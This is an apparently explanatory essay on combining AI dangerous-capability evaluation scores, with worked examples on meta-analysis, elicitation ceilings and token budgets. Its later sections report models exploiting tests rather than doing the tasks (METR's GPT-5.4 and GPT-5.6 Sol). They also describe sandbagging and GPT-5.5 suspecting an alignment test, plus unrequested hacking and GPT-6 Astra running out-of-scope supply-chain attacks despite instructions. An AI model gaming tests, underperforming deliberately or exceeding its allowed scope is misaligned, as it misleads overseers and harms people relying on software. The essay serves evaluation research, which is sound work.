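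$$\tau^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum a_i - \sum a_i^2/\sum a_i},$$

or zero if that is negative. Each score then gets a weight proportional to $1/(\sigma_i^2+\tau^2)$.

For A, B and C, $\tau$ is about 14 points, so much larger than any of the sampling errors that the weights are nearly equal, at 34%, 33% and 33%. The random-effects mean is 51%, with a standard error of 8.6 points and a 95% interval from 34% to 68%. Even with unlimited tasks in all three tests and the same $\tau$, the standard error would be 8.2 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only three evaluators. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 25 evaluators who differed as much as these do.

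Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it treats $\tau$ as known, and three scores give only a crude estimate of it. The Hartung–Knapp–Sidik–Jonkman adjustment allows for this uncertainty and gives an interval from about 15% to 88%. With two or three studies, Deeks and colleagues consider the simple interval very likely too narrow and the adjusted one often too wide, and they advise comparing the two.

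### What the 51% estimates

The random-effects mean estimates the average score that M would get over a population of test protocols, assuming that the protocols used in A, B and C are a random sample of that population. But nobody defined the population or drew the protocols at random. The mean depends on which protocols happen to be popular with evaluators. Suppose a fourth evaluator repeats Report A's test and gets 40% again. The mean falls to 48%, below the policy's threshold of 50%. If the fourth evaluator instead repeats Report C's test and gets 68%, the mean rises to 55%, above the threshold, even though M has not changed.

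Such an average might help a forecaster guess M's score in the next public report. The forecaster could reasonably treat existing protocols as a sample of what evaluators do, but would need to know how widely the scores spread as well as their mean. Meta-analysts express this spread as a prediction interval, the range in which a new study's underlying result would probably fall. For A, B and C, Deeks and colleagues' formula gives an interval from below 0% to above 100%, which is useless. They recommend prediction intervals only when there is a reasonable number of studies, for example five or more.

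By contrast, evaluators' habits don't matter for a safety policy about what M can do, and averaging C with two tests that gave M less help hides the most relevant result. If the policy instead concerns M's performance in the standard harness, the relevant figure is the 42.0% from A and B. C should be left out of that average because its harness and budget differ, which anyone can see from the form before looking at its score. Deeks and colleagues and Possolo and colleagues both advise against dropping a result only because it lies far from the others. In one comparison of tin in tomato paste that Possolo and colleagues reanalyse, the organisers set aside the lowest of five laboratory results because that laboratory had departed significantly from the agreed protocol.

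### The dispute over apples and oranges

Psychologists argued over this problem in the 1970s. In 1977 Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass published a meta-analysis of nearly 400 studies of psychotherapy, covering different therapies, patients and measures of success. On average, treated patients did about two-thirds of a standard deviation better than untreated ones. Critics said that the studies were too different to be averaged together.

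Eysenck (1978), in *An Exercise in Mega-Silliness*, objected that most of the studies were badly designed and that they differed in nearly every important respect. Some relied on therapists' own judgements of how their patients had done, and more subjective measures tended to produce larger reported benefits. Patients with different conditions also recover without treatment at different rates. Eysenck thought that feeding good and bad reports into a computer together meant abandoning critical judgement, and that only better experiments could settle whether psychotherapy worked.

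Glass and Smith replied in the same issue of the journal. They had included only studies with a control group, so recovery without treatment would affect both groups and cancel out. They had measured how subjective each outcome was and adjusted for it statistically. They had also found virtually no correlation between a study's results and features of good design, such as random assignment and blinding, so excluding the weaker studies would have discarded hundreds of findings without changing the answer. The study they considered probably the best, which compared two kinds of therapy, gave almost the same figure as their average.

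Deeks and colleagues take a middle position. They say that combining apples and oranges is meaningless for a question about apples but may be reasonable for a question about fruit. For example, a meta-analysis can sensibly estimate the average effect of a class of drugs from trials that each tested a different drug in the class. The objection persists in "Meaningless Means", a series on the research-methods blog Data Colada, which argues that published averages often include invalid tests of the question and combine results that have no common measure. One post is about a figure of 8.7% for the average effect of "nudges", small changes in how people are offered a choice.

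Glass and Smith's defence is weaker for dangerous-capability scores than it was for psychotherapy. A treatment effect is a difference between two groups in the same study, so much of the influence of that study's particular set-up cancels out. A capability score has no control group, so the influence of the particular harness, budget and tasks remains in it. The closest equivalent to a control group would be an older model that each evaluator runs alongside M. Each evaluator would then report the difference between the two scores, although the size of that difference could still depend on the set-up.

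Glass and Smith's other main argument was that they could ignore differences in design because they had checked and found that those differences did not affect the results. The differences between Reports A and C did affect the results, since M scored 26 points higher on the same tasks with C's harness and budget in the bridging experiment. Anyone who accepts Glass and Smith's reasoning should therefore not pool A and C. Three reports are also too few to adjust for the differences statistically, as Glass and Smith did. Deeks and colleagues advise against using meta-regression, the usual tool for this, with fewer than ten studies.

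### How measurement laboratories handle disagreement

Metrologists begin by defining the measurand, the quantity that a measurement is meant to capture. This can be difficult even for the width of a line on a computer chip. Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Titanic overconfidence* that a line can be wider at the bottom than at the top, so "linewidth" might mean the width at the top, the width at the bottom or some average. An electron microscope measures one small stretch of line, while X-ray scattering averages over a much larger area. Two methods can therefore report different quantities under the same name, as can two AI evaluators who both report "hacking ability".

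One remedy is to define the quantity by the procedure used to measure it. *A new certified reference material for size and shape analysis of nanorods* describes an interlaboratory study that used such operationally defined measurands for microscopic particles. The organisers also sent each of the eight laboratories a second material of known particle size, without identifying it, and used those results to validate the laboratories' other measurements. Similarly, before testing M, each AI evaluator could run an older model whose success rate on F was already well established. This would expose a faulty harness or grader before it affected M's score.

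In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure samples of the same material, and the organisers combine the results into a consensus value. NIST gives the example of measuring lead in wine, where each laboratory receives vials of the same wine and follows a specified protocol. Possolo and colleagues describe how national institutes then report each laboratory's distance from the consensus and the uncertainty in that distance, so readers can see which laboratories disagree with the rest. Reporting AI evaluators' scores in the same way, with each score's distance from the pooled score, would be more informative than reporting the pooled score alone.

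Even expert laboratories disagree more than they expect to. *Results of a CCPR Intercomparison of Spectral Irradiance Measurements by National Laboratories* compares measurements of light at different wavelengths. In the infrared, 48 of 102 results differed from NIST's by more than 1.1 times the combined stated uncertainty. According to the paper, this count depends on the laboratories' own estimates of their uncertainty, some of which were very low. Metrologists call the excess variation dark uncertainty and measure it with $\tau$ in the random-effects model.

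The meaning of a consensus value depends on why the scores disagree. *Statistical Interpretation of Key Comparison Reference Value and Degrees of Equivalence* (Kacker, Datla and Parr, 2003) considers three cases, in which laboratory effects are absent, random or systematic. A's and B's scores for M fit the first case, as far as anyone can tell. C's score fits the third, because it differs from the other two in a known direction and for a known reason, the harness and budget. The random-effects model suits the second case, where evaluators vary for unidentified reasons and no one has grounds to expect any particular evaluator's score to be high or low.

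Ignoring dark uncertainty can make a result look far more precise than it is. Dixson and colleagues reanalyse three measurements of the same chip lines, each with a 95% interval:

| Method | Width in nanometres |
|---|---|
| Transmission electron microscope | 12.9 ± 0.3 |
| Scanning electron microscope | 13.4 ± 0.2 |
| X-ray scattering | 12.6 ± 0.3 |

The random-effects model gives 13.0 ± 0.8 nanometres. A model that assumes a single common value gives an uncertainty up to five times smaller. An industry roadmap sets a target of ± 0.17 nanometres by 2028 and recommends combining methods to reach it, which Dixson and colleagues think invites overconfidence. They also advise against enlarging the stated uncertainties only until the $Q$ test no longer detects a disagreement. In this example, that happened when the added variance was only a quarter of the amount needed to account for the disagreement.

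### Why agreement is weak evidence

Of the same three measurements, the transmission microscope and X-ray results are marginally consistent with each other. Someone who had only those two could have averaged them and published a precise width, which the scanning microscope's result would have contradicted. Dixson and colleagues conclude that even when a few results appear consistent, it remains questionable whether the methods measured the same quantity.

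Different quantities can happen to have similar values, as in the example of the missing token budget. Shared errors also make scores agree more closely than independent errors would, because an error common to two scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A low $Q$ may therefore reflect a shared grader rather than accuracy.

$Q$ also has low power, meaning that it often misses a real difference. If B's conditions had truly been 10 points easier than A's, with 200 tasks in one evaluation and 100 in the other, a $Q$ test at the usual 5% level would miss the difference about six times in ten. Possolo and colleagues recommend the more lenient 10% level because overlooking real disagreement is worse than a false alarm, but even then the test would miss the difference about half the time. They consider any comparison with fewer than ten laboratories small for this purpose.

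In the tomato-paste comparison, for example, the organisers set aside the laboratory that had departed from the protocol, and $Q$ for the remaining four was 3.9, well within what chance could produce. Yet the 95% interval for $\tau$ ran from zero to 8.8 milligrams per kilogram, about eight times the typical laboratory's stated standard uncertainty, so the data were compatible with both perfect agreement and serious disagreement.

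The two fields differ on how to use such a weak test. Deeks and colleagues say that analysts should not use a test for heterogeneity to choose between a common-value and a random-effects model. Possolo and colleagues start their decision tree with $Q$. As a safeguard, they still recommend the DerSimonian–Laird average when the test detects no heterogeneity and the results look normally distributed. That average reduces to the ordinary inverse-variance average only if the estimate of $\tau$ is zero. For A and B the estimate is zero, so both averages are 42.0%.

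That zero is unreliable because two scores contain almost no information about how much evaluators differ. The method that Possolo and colleagues used for the tomato paste gives a 95% interval for $\tau$ from zero to about 135 points for A and B, which is wider than the whole percentage scale. Dixson and colleagues advise assuming that results are inconsistent when there are only a few of them, unless there is separate evidence that they are consistent. For A and B that evidence is the matching form, and without it a $Q$ of 1.0 would not have justified averaging them.

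## Combining tests of the most a model can do

It made sense to average reports A and B because both estimate M's accuracy in the standard harness with 2 million tokens. A policy about what a well-equipped attacker could get M to do depends instead on M's elicitation ceiling, which tests mostly underestimate.

### Why the average is too low

Suppose the policy allows 50 million tokens per task, any harness, one attempt and no safeguards. Call these resources $R$. For a test protocol $\pi$ that stays within $R$, let $s(\pi)$ be the share of tasks in F that M would solve on average if the evaluator repeated the test many times. The ceiling $\theta_R$ is the largest $s(\pi)$ that any such protocol could reach. For any set of protocols within $R$ and any weights,

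$$\sum_i w_i\, s(\pi_i) \;\le\; \max_i s(\pi_i) \;\le\; \theta_R.$$

By definition, no protocol within $R$ can exceed the ceiling, so each report estimates a lower bound on it, as long as every pass is genuine. The average of several lower bounds can't exceed the largest of them, so the largest is the stronger bound.

Each score therefore has two errors. Sampling error can make the score too high or too low, and it shrinks as tasks are added. The protocol's shortfall can only make the score too low, however many tasks there are. This shortfall is large for A and B, since M scored 26 points higher with C's harness and budget in the bridging experiment. C's protocol also has a shortfall, but its size is unknown.

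Small omissions in a test can together cause a large shortfall in measured performance. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate this in *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that test language models, using nine aspects of a test, such as the tools and the reasoning setting. If an evaluator's choice on each aspect keeps 95% of the model's performance and the losses multiply, 63% is left. They add that this figure is only illustrative, because real aspects interact and can compensate for one another.

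### A lower bound from the best report

Report C's score of 68% has a standard error of 4.7 points. A one-sided 95% lower bound is a figure calculated by a method that lands below the true value 95% of the time. For a score like this one it lies 1.645 standard errors down:

$$68 - 1.645 \times 4.7 \approx 60.$$

The random-effects mean of A, B and C was 51%, just above the policy's threshold of 50%. C alone puts M's ceiling above about 60%. A and B are not evidence against that, because we would expect M to fail a weak test often whether its ceiling is 60% or 90%. Report D's 2% is also a true lower bound on what M can do, but it is too low to be useful.

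This calculation assumes that somebody chose C in advance. Anyone who looks at several scores and picks the highest will tend to pick one that is too high by chance. If three evaluators ran identical tests, each with a standard error of 4.7 points, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 4 points on average. With ten evaluators, the average excess would be about 7 points.

The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the permitted error among the reports. With three reports, each bound can have a 1.67% chance (5%/3) of being too high, which puts it 2.13 standard errors below the reported score. The chance that any of the three is too high is then at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. The corrected bounds are 33% for A, 35% for B and 58% for C, so the lower bound on the ceiling is 58%, the highest of the three.

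Comparing the bounds is safer than comparing the scores. A small test in which M solved 8 of 10 tasks would have the highest score, 80%, but its lower bound would be about 49% even before any correction.

The correction for selection can legitimately be reduced or avoided in three ways. A and B used the same protocol, so pooling them first leaves two candidates instead of three, and C's bound becomes 59%. If the person doing the pooling chose C from the form before seeing the scores, because its harness and budget were the strongest, no correction is needed and the 60% stands. An evaluator can also choose the set-up on one set of tasks and score it on another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR picks and adjusts a harness on a small development set, then runs the model on a separate, larger test set.

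### Counting the tasks that anyone solved

When two teams test a model on the same tasks and publish the result for each task, a reader can count the tasks that at least one team got the model to solve. Suppose two teams give M the same 100 tasks from F. M solves 40 with one team and 46 with the other, including 30 that it solves with both. It therefore solves $40 + 46 - 30 = 56$ tasks with at least one team, ten more than the higher score.

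The 56% is the score of a combined protocol in which somebody tries both teams' set-ups on every task and keeps whichever result is right. It is a fair lower bound on the ceiling if the stated resources include both harnesses, both budgets and some way to recognise success. In F, success is easy to recognise because an attacker knows when they have retrieved the hidden text. The 56% doesn't estimate what M achieves in one attempt, how reliably it solves those 56 tasks, or the ceiling under a policy that allows only one attempt.

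A union also grows with the number of attempts, even when no evaluator uses a new method. Suppose again that M has a 90% chance of solving each of three-eighths of the tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of the rest. On average, it solves 40% of the tasks in one attempt, 49% in at least one of two, and 98% in at least one of 32. The union of two runs for one model therefore can't be meaningfully compared with the union of thirty for another.

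Real models improve less than that with repetition. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports results on a private set of 290 very hard mathematics problems. The best score on a single run was 29%. Over 32 runs GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once, but the first doubling of runs added 5.4 percentage points and the last only 1.5. Epoch then drew ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, and it solved none of them. Epoch guessed that the share of problems GPT-5 solves at least once would level off below 50%.

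Adding all of Epoch's other runs, by any model, raised the number of problems solved at least once to 165, or 57%. Epoch sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model, and at least two groups solved 140 of the 165 problems. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group did, while ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14. New tools added more solved problems than new attempts did, which is a reason to prefer a second evaluator whose set-up differs from the first's.

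No single model solved all the problems counted in the 57%, so it isn't any model's ceiling. Epoch used it to judge what later models might soon do reliably, and notes that this reasoning holds only where guessing almost never works. On a four-option quiz, a model guessing at random would answer nearly every question correctly at least once in 32 attempts.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a case similar to that of the two teams, but involving a single model. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in its web app and six in Epoch's harness. The scores were identical, but the two runs solved some different problems, so together they solved eight (17%).

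### How much a larger budget adds

Whether C's 68% is close to the most M can do depends partly on whether M's score was still rising when its tokens ran out. AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) gives the best evidence on how often that happens. It covers tests of six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. It also includes earlier AISI results for two hacking tests, which bring the total to 12 models.

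In the main experiment, the model had ten runs at each task, with up to 999 submissions per run. The harness summarised earlier work when the record grew too long. In half the runs, it reported whether each answer was right ("oracle feedback"), and in the other half it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. These budgets were much larger than evaluators usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → tested budget (tokens) | Average gain, in points | Models still improving at the largest budget |
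|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | One of six without feedback, two with it |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | Some, with no clear pattern |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | None |
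| AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Up to 50 million | Not given | All ten |
| The Last Ones | Up to 100 million | Not given | Three of five |

Results varied widely between models around these averages, especially on the first two benchmarks. The small gains on software were measured from budgets that were already large. The Decoder reports that success rates on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens.

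To decide whether a model was still improving, McFadyen and colleagues compared its score $y$ at the largest budget with its score at half that budget:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

$g$ is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treated anything under one point as a plateau. An evaluator can calculate it from the logs of a finished test. If M had solved 64 of C's tasks by 25 million tokens and 68 by 50 million, $g$ would be about 13, which is too high to treat 68% as the most M can do with unlimited tokens.

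A plateau is weaker evidence than a rise. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off probably because the task was beyond it, while Claude Mythos Preview did so after completing most of the steps. A curve can also flatten because the harness doesn't let the model make good use of more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness throughout and call their results a conservative lower bound. Their FrontierMath results rest on only twelve problems.

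They also found that no single way of dividing tokens among runs is always best. Splitting a fixed total among ten short runs, and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the average rose by only 3 points, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The better arrangement varies by model, so an evaluator who tries only one may miss it.

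Feedback matters in a similar way. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether it was right and 9 when it did not. In both cases, a run counted as correct if any of its submissions was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, results fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. An attacker who can see that a break-in has worked might get the higher score, but a user who has no way to check answers would not.

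Anyone taking the highest of several published scores has to know that each test stayed within the stated resources, but often can't. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources of scores on these benchmarks gave no token limit.

### False passes

All of this depends on passes being genuine. False passes can push a score above the ceiling, so if there are any, the highest score is the first to suspect. In the customer-service experiment, taking the higher pass rate would have meant choosing the lenient language-model judge over native scoring.

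A few false passes can change a decision. Suppose a reviewer reads C's transcripts and finds that in 8 of the 68 successes a misconfigured log file contained the hidden text, so M never had to break in. C's score would fall to 60% and its lower bound to about 52%, or just under 50% with the correction for three reports. The case for M being over the threshold would then be marginal.

According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, based on the model's success rate. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting the test instead of doing the task, and the estimate dropped to about 6 hours. METR now uses keyword searches, language models and manual review to flag suspicious runs, and several people check the flagged runs before METR rescores them.

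The review mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol, as its three time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours show. Averaging them would give at least 117 hours, or about 60 if one averaged the logarithms, and no rule about cheating would produce either figure. Because all three values come from the same runs, averaging them would not reduce the effect of luck. They differ because they measure different things, and a figure that counts cheating as success is of no use to someone interested in honest solutions.

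The middle value also has a defect. METR explains that discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. As a result, the 95% interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours. METR considers its task suite unreliable above 16 hours.

Counting cheating attempts as failures is the only one of the three rules that errs on the low side, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. If one of the three results must serve as a lower bound, it should be the 11.3 hours, or more cautiously the 5 hours at the bottom of its interval. Even this bound assumes that METR caught nearly all the cheating, and METR doesn't regard the figure as robust. METR also thinks that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the number of false passes may differ between two evaluators of the same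 model.

### From a low score to a claim of safety

Before a release, a developer usually wants to show that M is below a threshold, but a lower bound can only show that M is above one. The developer therefore needs a separate argument that nobody will get much more out of the model than the testers did. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lays out what that argument has to cover.

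A user might build a better harness than the evaluator's, so the testers must be at least as capable as the users they represent. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model. The comparison is fairly simple as long as conditions stay fixed. When methods improve, the developer has to test again, which works only if the model stays on the developer's servers. Once the developer publishes the weights, no hired team can represent everything that outside researchers may later do with them.

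The other part concerns the model, which might do worse in a test than in use. It might tend to avoid harmful tasks, or imitate what a person would do when it could do better. It might also underperform deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging.

Redwood describes two defences against a model holding back. The first is to prompt a version of the model that its developer has trained to help with any request. This training should remove a general reluctance, which would also show up during training, but it may not remove sandbagging that the model reserves for the few most important tests. The second, stronger defence is to train the model on the dangerous task itself. Its score on the test tasks should then be close to what it can do, provided that it holds back on the training tasks, that holding back lowers its reward, and that training removes behaviour that lowers reward.

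Each of those steps can fail. An evaluator with ten dangerous tasks might train on five and test on the other five, and the model might sandbag on only one of the test tasks, such as one about colluding with another model. Human demonstrations may be worse than the model's own best strategy. For example, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. In reinforcement learning, a model can avoid trying the strategy that would succeed, so training never rewards that strategy.

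Researchers can test these defences by building a model that underperforms on purpose and checking whether their methods recover the hidden ability. Redwood thinks a few varied successes would be reassuring. But the researchers know what to look for only because they have already seen the model perform well, so the exercise can't reveal an ability that no one has ever drawn out.

The likelihood of sandbagging is uncertain. Redwood doubted that the models it considered could sandbag selectively. AISI has found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when the prompt asks them to. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a harder case, in which the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove the ability or block its release. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still answered correctly almost every time. However, in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed clear signs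 that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. The good behaviour may therefore not carry over to situations that look less like a test.

When scores are pooled, sandbagging is another shared error, because it would lower every evaluator's score. The lower bound from Report C holds even if M was sandbagging, since M still solved the tasks that the bound is based on.

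### Budgets that no attacker would pay for

One objection to using the maximum is that an evaluator who spends very heavily on every task will set it, even if no real attacker would spend as much. Adding more evaluators can raise the maximum but never lower it. OpenAI similarly warns that too large a budget in tests of safeguards can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

The estimand should specify the resources. If $R$ is fixed at 50 million tokens, a result from a test that used 500 million doesn't count towards the ceiling. The test may still be useful if its logs record how many tokens M had used when it solved each task, because the evaluator can then work out the score at 50 million. AISI fixes resources this way when it labels its hacking time horizon with the 2.5-million-token budget.

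A policy can also use more than one budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range, since the high end is relevant to well-funded attackers and the low end to everyone else. For M there are two points:

| Tokens per task | Evidence | Score | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | A and B, pooled | 42% | 37% |
| 50 million | C | 68% | 60% |

To set the resources for a test, evaluators have to judge what resources attackers would have, and large token budgets can cost less than they sound. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for AISI's earlier runs on The Last Ones, which had budgets of up to 100 million tokens. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If an attempt costs $80 and M succeeds one time in twenty, an attacker who can keep trying should expect to pay about $1,600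 for a success. A policy meant to cover attackers who can spend that much should treat the task as within M's reach, even though M scores only 5% on it.

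## Averaging an elicitation ceiling with deployed behaviour

Report C puts M's elicitation ceiling above about 60%. In Report D, the public product solved 2% of tasks from the same family, and in Report E, M attempted unrequested hacking in 1% of ordinary work sessions. All three results can be true of one model. C's evaluator measured what M can do with a lot of help, while D's measured what a member of the public gets by asking plainly.

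The equal-weight average of all five reports is 31.4%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. M did not score near that in any test. The average also isn't a percentage of any one thing, because four of the scores are percentages of tasks solved and E's is the percentage of sessions with an attempt. The inverse-variance average of 2.9% is close to D's and E's scores only because those two reports get nearly all the weight, and it is not an estimate of either score.

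Sample size only partly explains their weight. The variance of a score $p$ from $n$ tasks is $p(1-p)/n$, which is small when $p$ is near zero. Even if C and D had used 100 tasks each, D would still have got eleven times C's weight. Inverse-variance weighting therefore gives more weight to tests in which M rarely succeeds, which tend to be the tests with safeguards on.

More data would make the average more precise but not more meaningful. If all five evaluators collected ten times as many results and got the same percentages, the inverse-variance average would still be 2.9%. Its 95% interval would shrink from 2.0–3.7% to 2.6–3.1%, which contains none of the five scores.

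Like the random-effects mean of A, B and C, the equal-weight average depends on which tests evaluators choose to run. If three more evaluators repeated D's test and each got 2%, the average would fall to 20%, whereas if they repeated C's test and each got 68%, it would rise to 45%. A developer could therefore lower the average by paying for more tests of its public product.

### Different models with the same average

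Another invented model, K, has a ceiling of 70%, and the product built on it solves none of the tasks. Model L, also invented, has a ceiling of 36%, and its product solves 34%. Each model's two scores average 35%, as do C's and D's scores for M.

The two models call for different responses. K is over the policy's 50% threshold and would be dangerous in the hands of anyone who got past its safeguards. Its developer needs to protect the weights from theft, restrict access to the version without safeguards, and keep looking for ways around the filters. L is under the threshold, but its safeguards stop almost nothing, and its developer should find out why. An attacker would gain little by stealing L's weights, because the public product already does nearly everything L can do.

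If $c$ is the ceiling and $d$ the deployed rate, the average is $(c+d)/2$. The deployed rate can't exceed the ceiling when both cover the same tasks and the stated resources include everything the product offers. An average of 35% could then come from any ceiling between 35% and 70%, so it doesn't determine whether the model is over the threshold. It also omits the gap $c-d$, which is 70 points for K and 2 for L.

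Changes over time can cancel out in the same way. Suppose the next version of L has a ceiling of 56% and better filters that cut its deployed rate to 14%. The average is still 35%, although the model has crossed the threshold.

Reynolds gives a real example of cancellation, from a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median net change in score was under one percentage point, but the median of the average absolute change per question was nearly seven points. Reynolds notes that nobody can work out the changes on individual questions from the net change.

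### Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities and propensities as dispositions, which are properties defined by what would happen under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if somebody hit it hard enough, even if nobody ever does.

To measure a disposition, an evaluator holds the system fixed, varies some feature of its situation and records how the probability of the behaviour changes. Voudouris and colleagues write this probability as $p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$, where $v$ is the behaviour, $\pi$ is the context and $\theta$ is the system's properties. For a capability, the features that matter are demands, such as how many steps an attack needs or how unfamiliar the weakness is. For a propensity, they are incentives, such as whether the prompt makes a harmful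 act sound justified or whether the model sees signs of monitoring. Voudouris and colleagues regard capabilities and propensities as conceptually independent.

On this view, Report E gives one point on a curve that relates how often M attempts hacking to its incentive to do so. That point is for ordinary office work, and M might attempt hacking much more often if it could not finish its assignment any other way. Reports A, B and C concern a different curve, on which M's scores fall as tasks get harder. An average of C and E combines a point from each curve, although there is no way to convert task difficulty into strength of incentive.

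Report D differs from Report C in what it measures. Voudouris and colleagues compare a model behind filters to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, and a hard enough shake may break it. They want evaluators to state whether they are measuring the model alone or the model with its filters, and suggest that measurements of each can inform the other.

Voudouris and colleagues would also object to A's 40% on its own. They compare a benchmark score to taking the temperature of a cup of tea with eight improvised indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand. If five of the eight react, the tea's temperature is given as 62.5%. That number tends to rise with the real temperature, but it also depends on which indicators were available. They would instead work out in advance what makes a task hard, then find the level of difficulty at which the model starts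 to fail. They concede that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes tasks hard for AI models, and they illustrate their method with toy examples instead of experiments.

The objection is fair if someone uses A's 40% to predict performance on harder tasks outside F. It matters less for a policy about the share of F that M can solve, because that share is what A estimates. The five-report average has no such use, because no policy concerns a mix of hacking tasks and office sessions in those proportions.

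A small experiment on a harmless behaviour shows that the rate on request and the rate in ordinary use can differ widely. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) asked GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for short stories and practical advice, then looked for solutions that relied on miracles, unexplained coincidences and the like. None of the 300 answers contained one (95% interval 0% to 1.2%). When asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 75 of 90 trials, or 83%. Averaging the two rates with equal weights gives 42%, and pooling the counts gives 19%, but neither figure is the rate in ordinary use or the rate on request.

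Shigemura's result of zero is less certain than its interval suggests, because Shigemura alone labelled the answers and counted doubtful cases as ordinary solutions. Listing examples of miracles is also a different task from building a story around one, so the outcome changed along with the request.

### Measuring a propensity

As in Report E, evaluators usually measure a propensity by counting how often a behaviour occurs over a set of prompts. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that places the model on a scale instead. The method is based on the observation that more capability generally helps with a task, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can hurt performance.

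Imagine a model that likes red things and must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds \$100 and the blue one \$101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds \$200, only a much stronger preference does. Each question therefore has an "ideal band", a range of the propensity within which the model will probably answer correctly. For a model with propensity $\theta$ and a band from $b_l$ to $b_u$,

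$$P(\text{correct}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The first $\sigma$ factor is small when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much. The number $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and $A$ scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second factor becomes 1 and the formula becomes a standard curve for a capability.

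Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. For each they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that ability would not limit the score. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and ten models from the Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each model ran with no special instructions and then with seven system prompts, which ranged from a strong push one way through neutral to a strong push the other. In most cases the measured propensity followed the push closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more, but Nemotron's introversion hardly moved (0.12).

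They then examined whether propensities help predict results on unfamiliar tasks. They trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right from how much each question demands of 18 capabilities, then added annotations for three of the propensities. The questions came from six existing benchmarks, none designed around a propensity, and a second set of twelve models answered them. When the classifier trained on five benchmarks and predicted the sixth, the annotations raised its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, for ten of the twelve models. The average gain was 0.019 ($p = 0.0068$). When it trained on questions from all six benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, too small to distinguish from zero.

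That improvement is modest, and none of the four propensities is dangerous in itself. Still, the experiment shows how one prediction can use both kinds of information without averaging them. The classifier takes capability demands and propensity demands as separate inputs and learns from data how much each matters for a given question.

### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

Some results are hard to classify as either capability or propensity. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra conducts unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack harms people by compromising software they rely on. AISI tested Astra before its public release, with its cyber classifiers (filters designed to block this kind of activity) switched off.

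Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The models were in a security test, but the software they attacked was outside the test's scope.

Although AISI had switched off a safeguard, as capability evaluators usually do, 29.2% is too low to be an informative lower bound on Astra's ceiling. AISI had not asked for these attacks and was not trying to find out how many Astra could complete. Astra did far better at an attack that AISI requested. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra took control of AISI's Zero Energy network in all 11 completed runs, while Sol failed every time.

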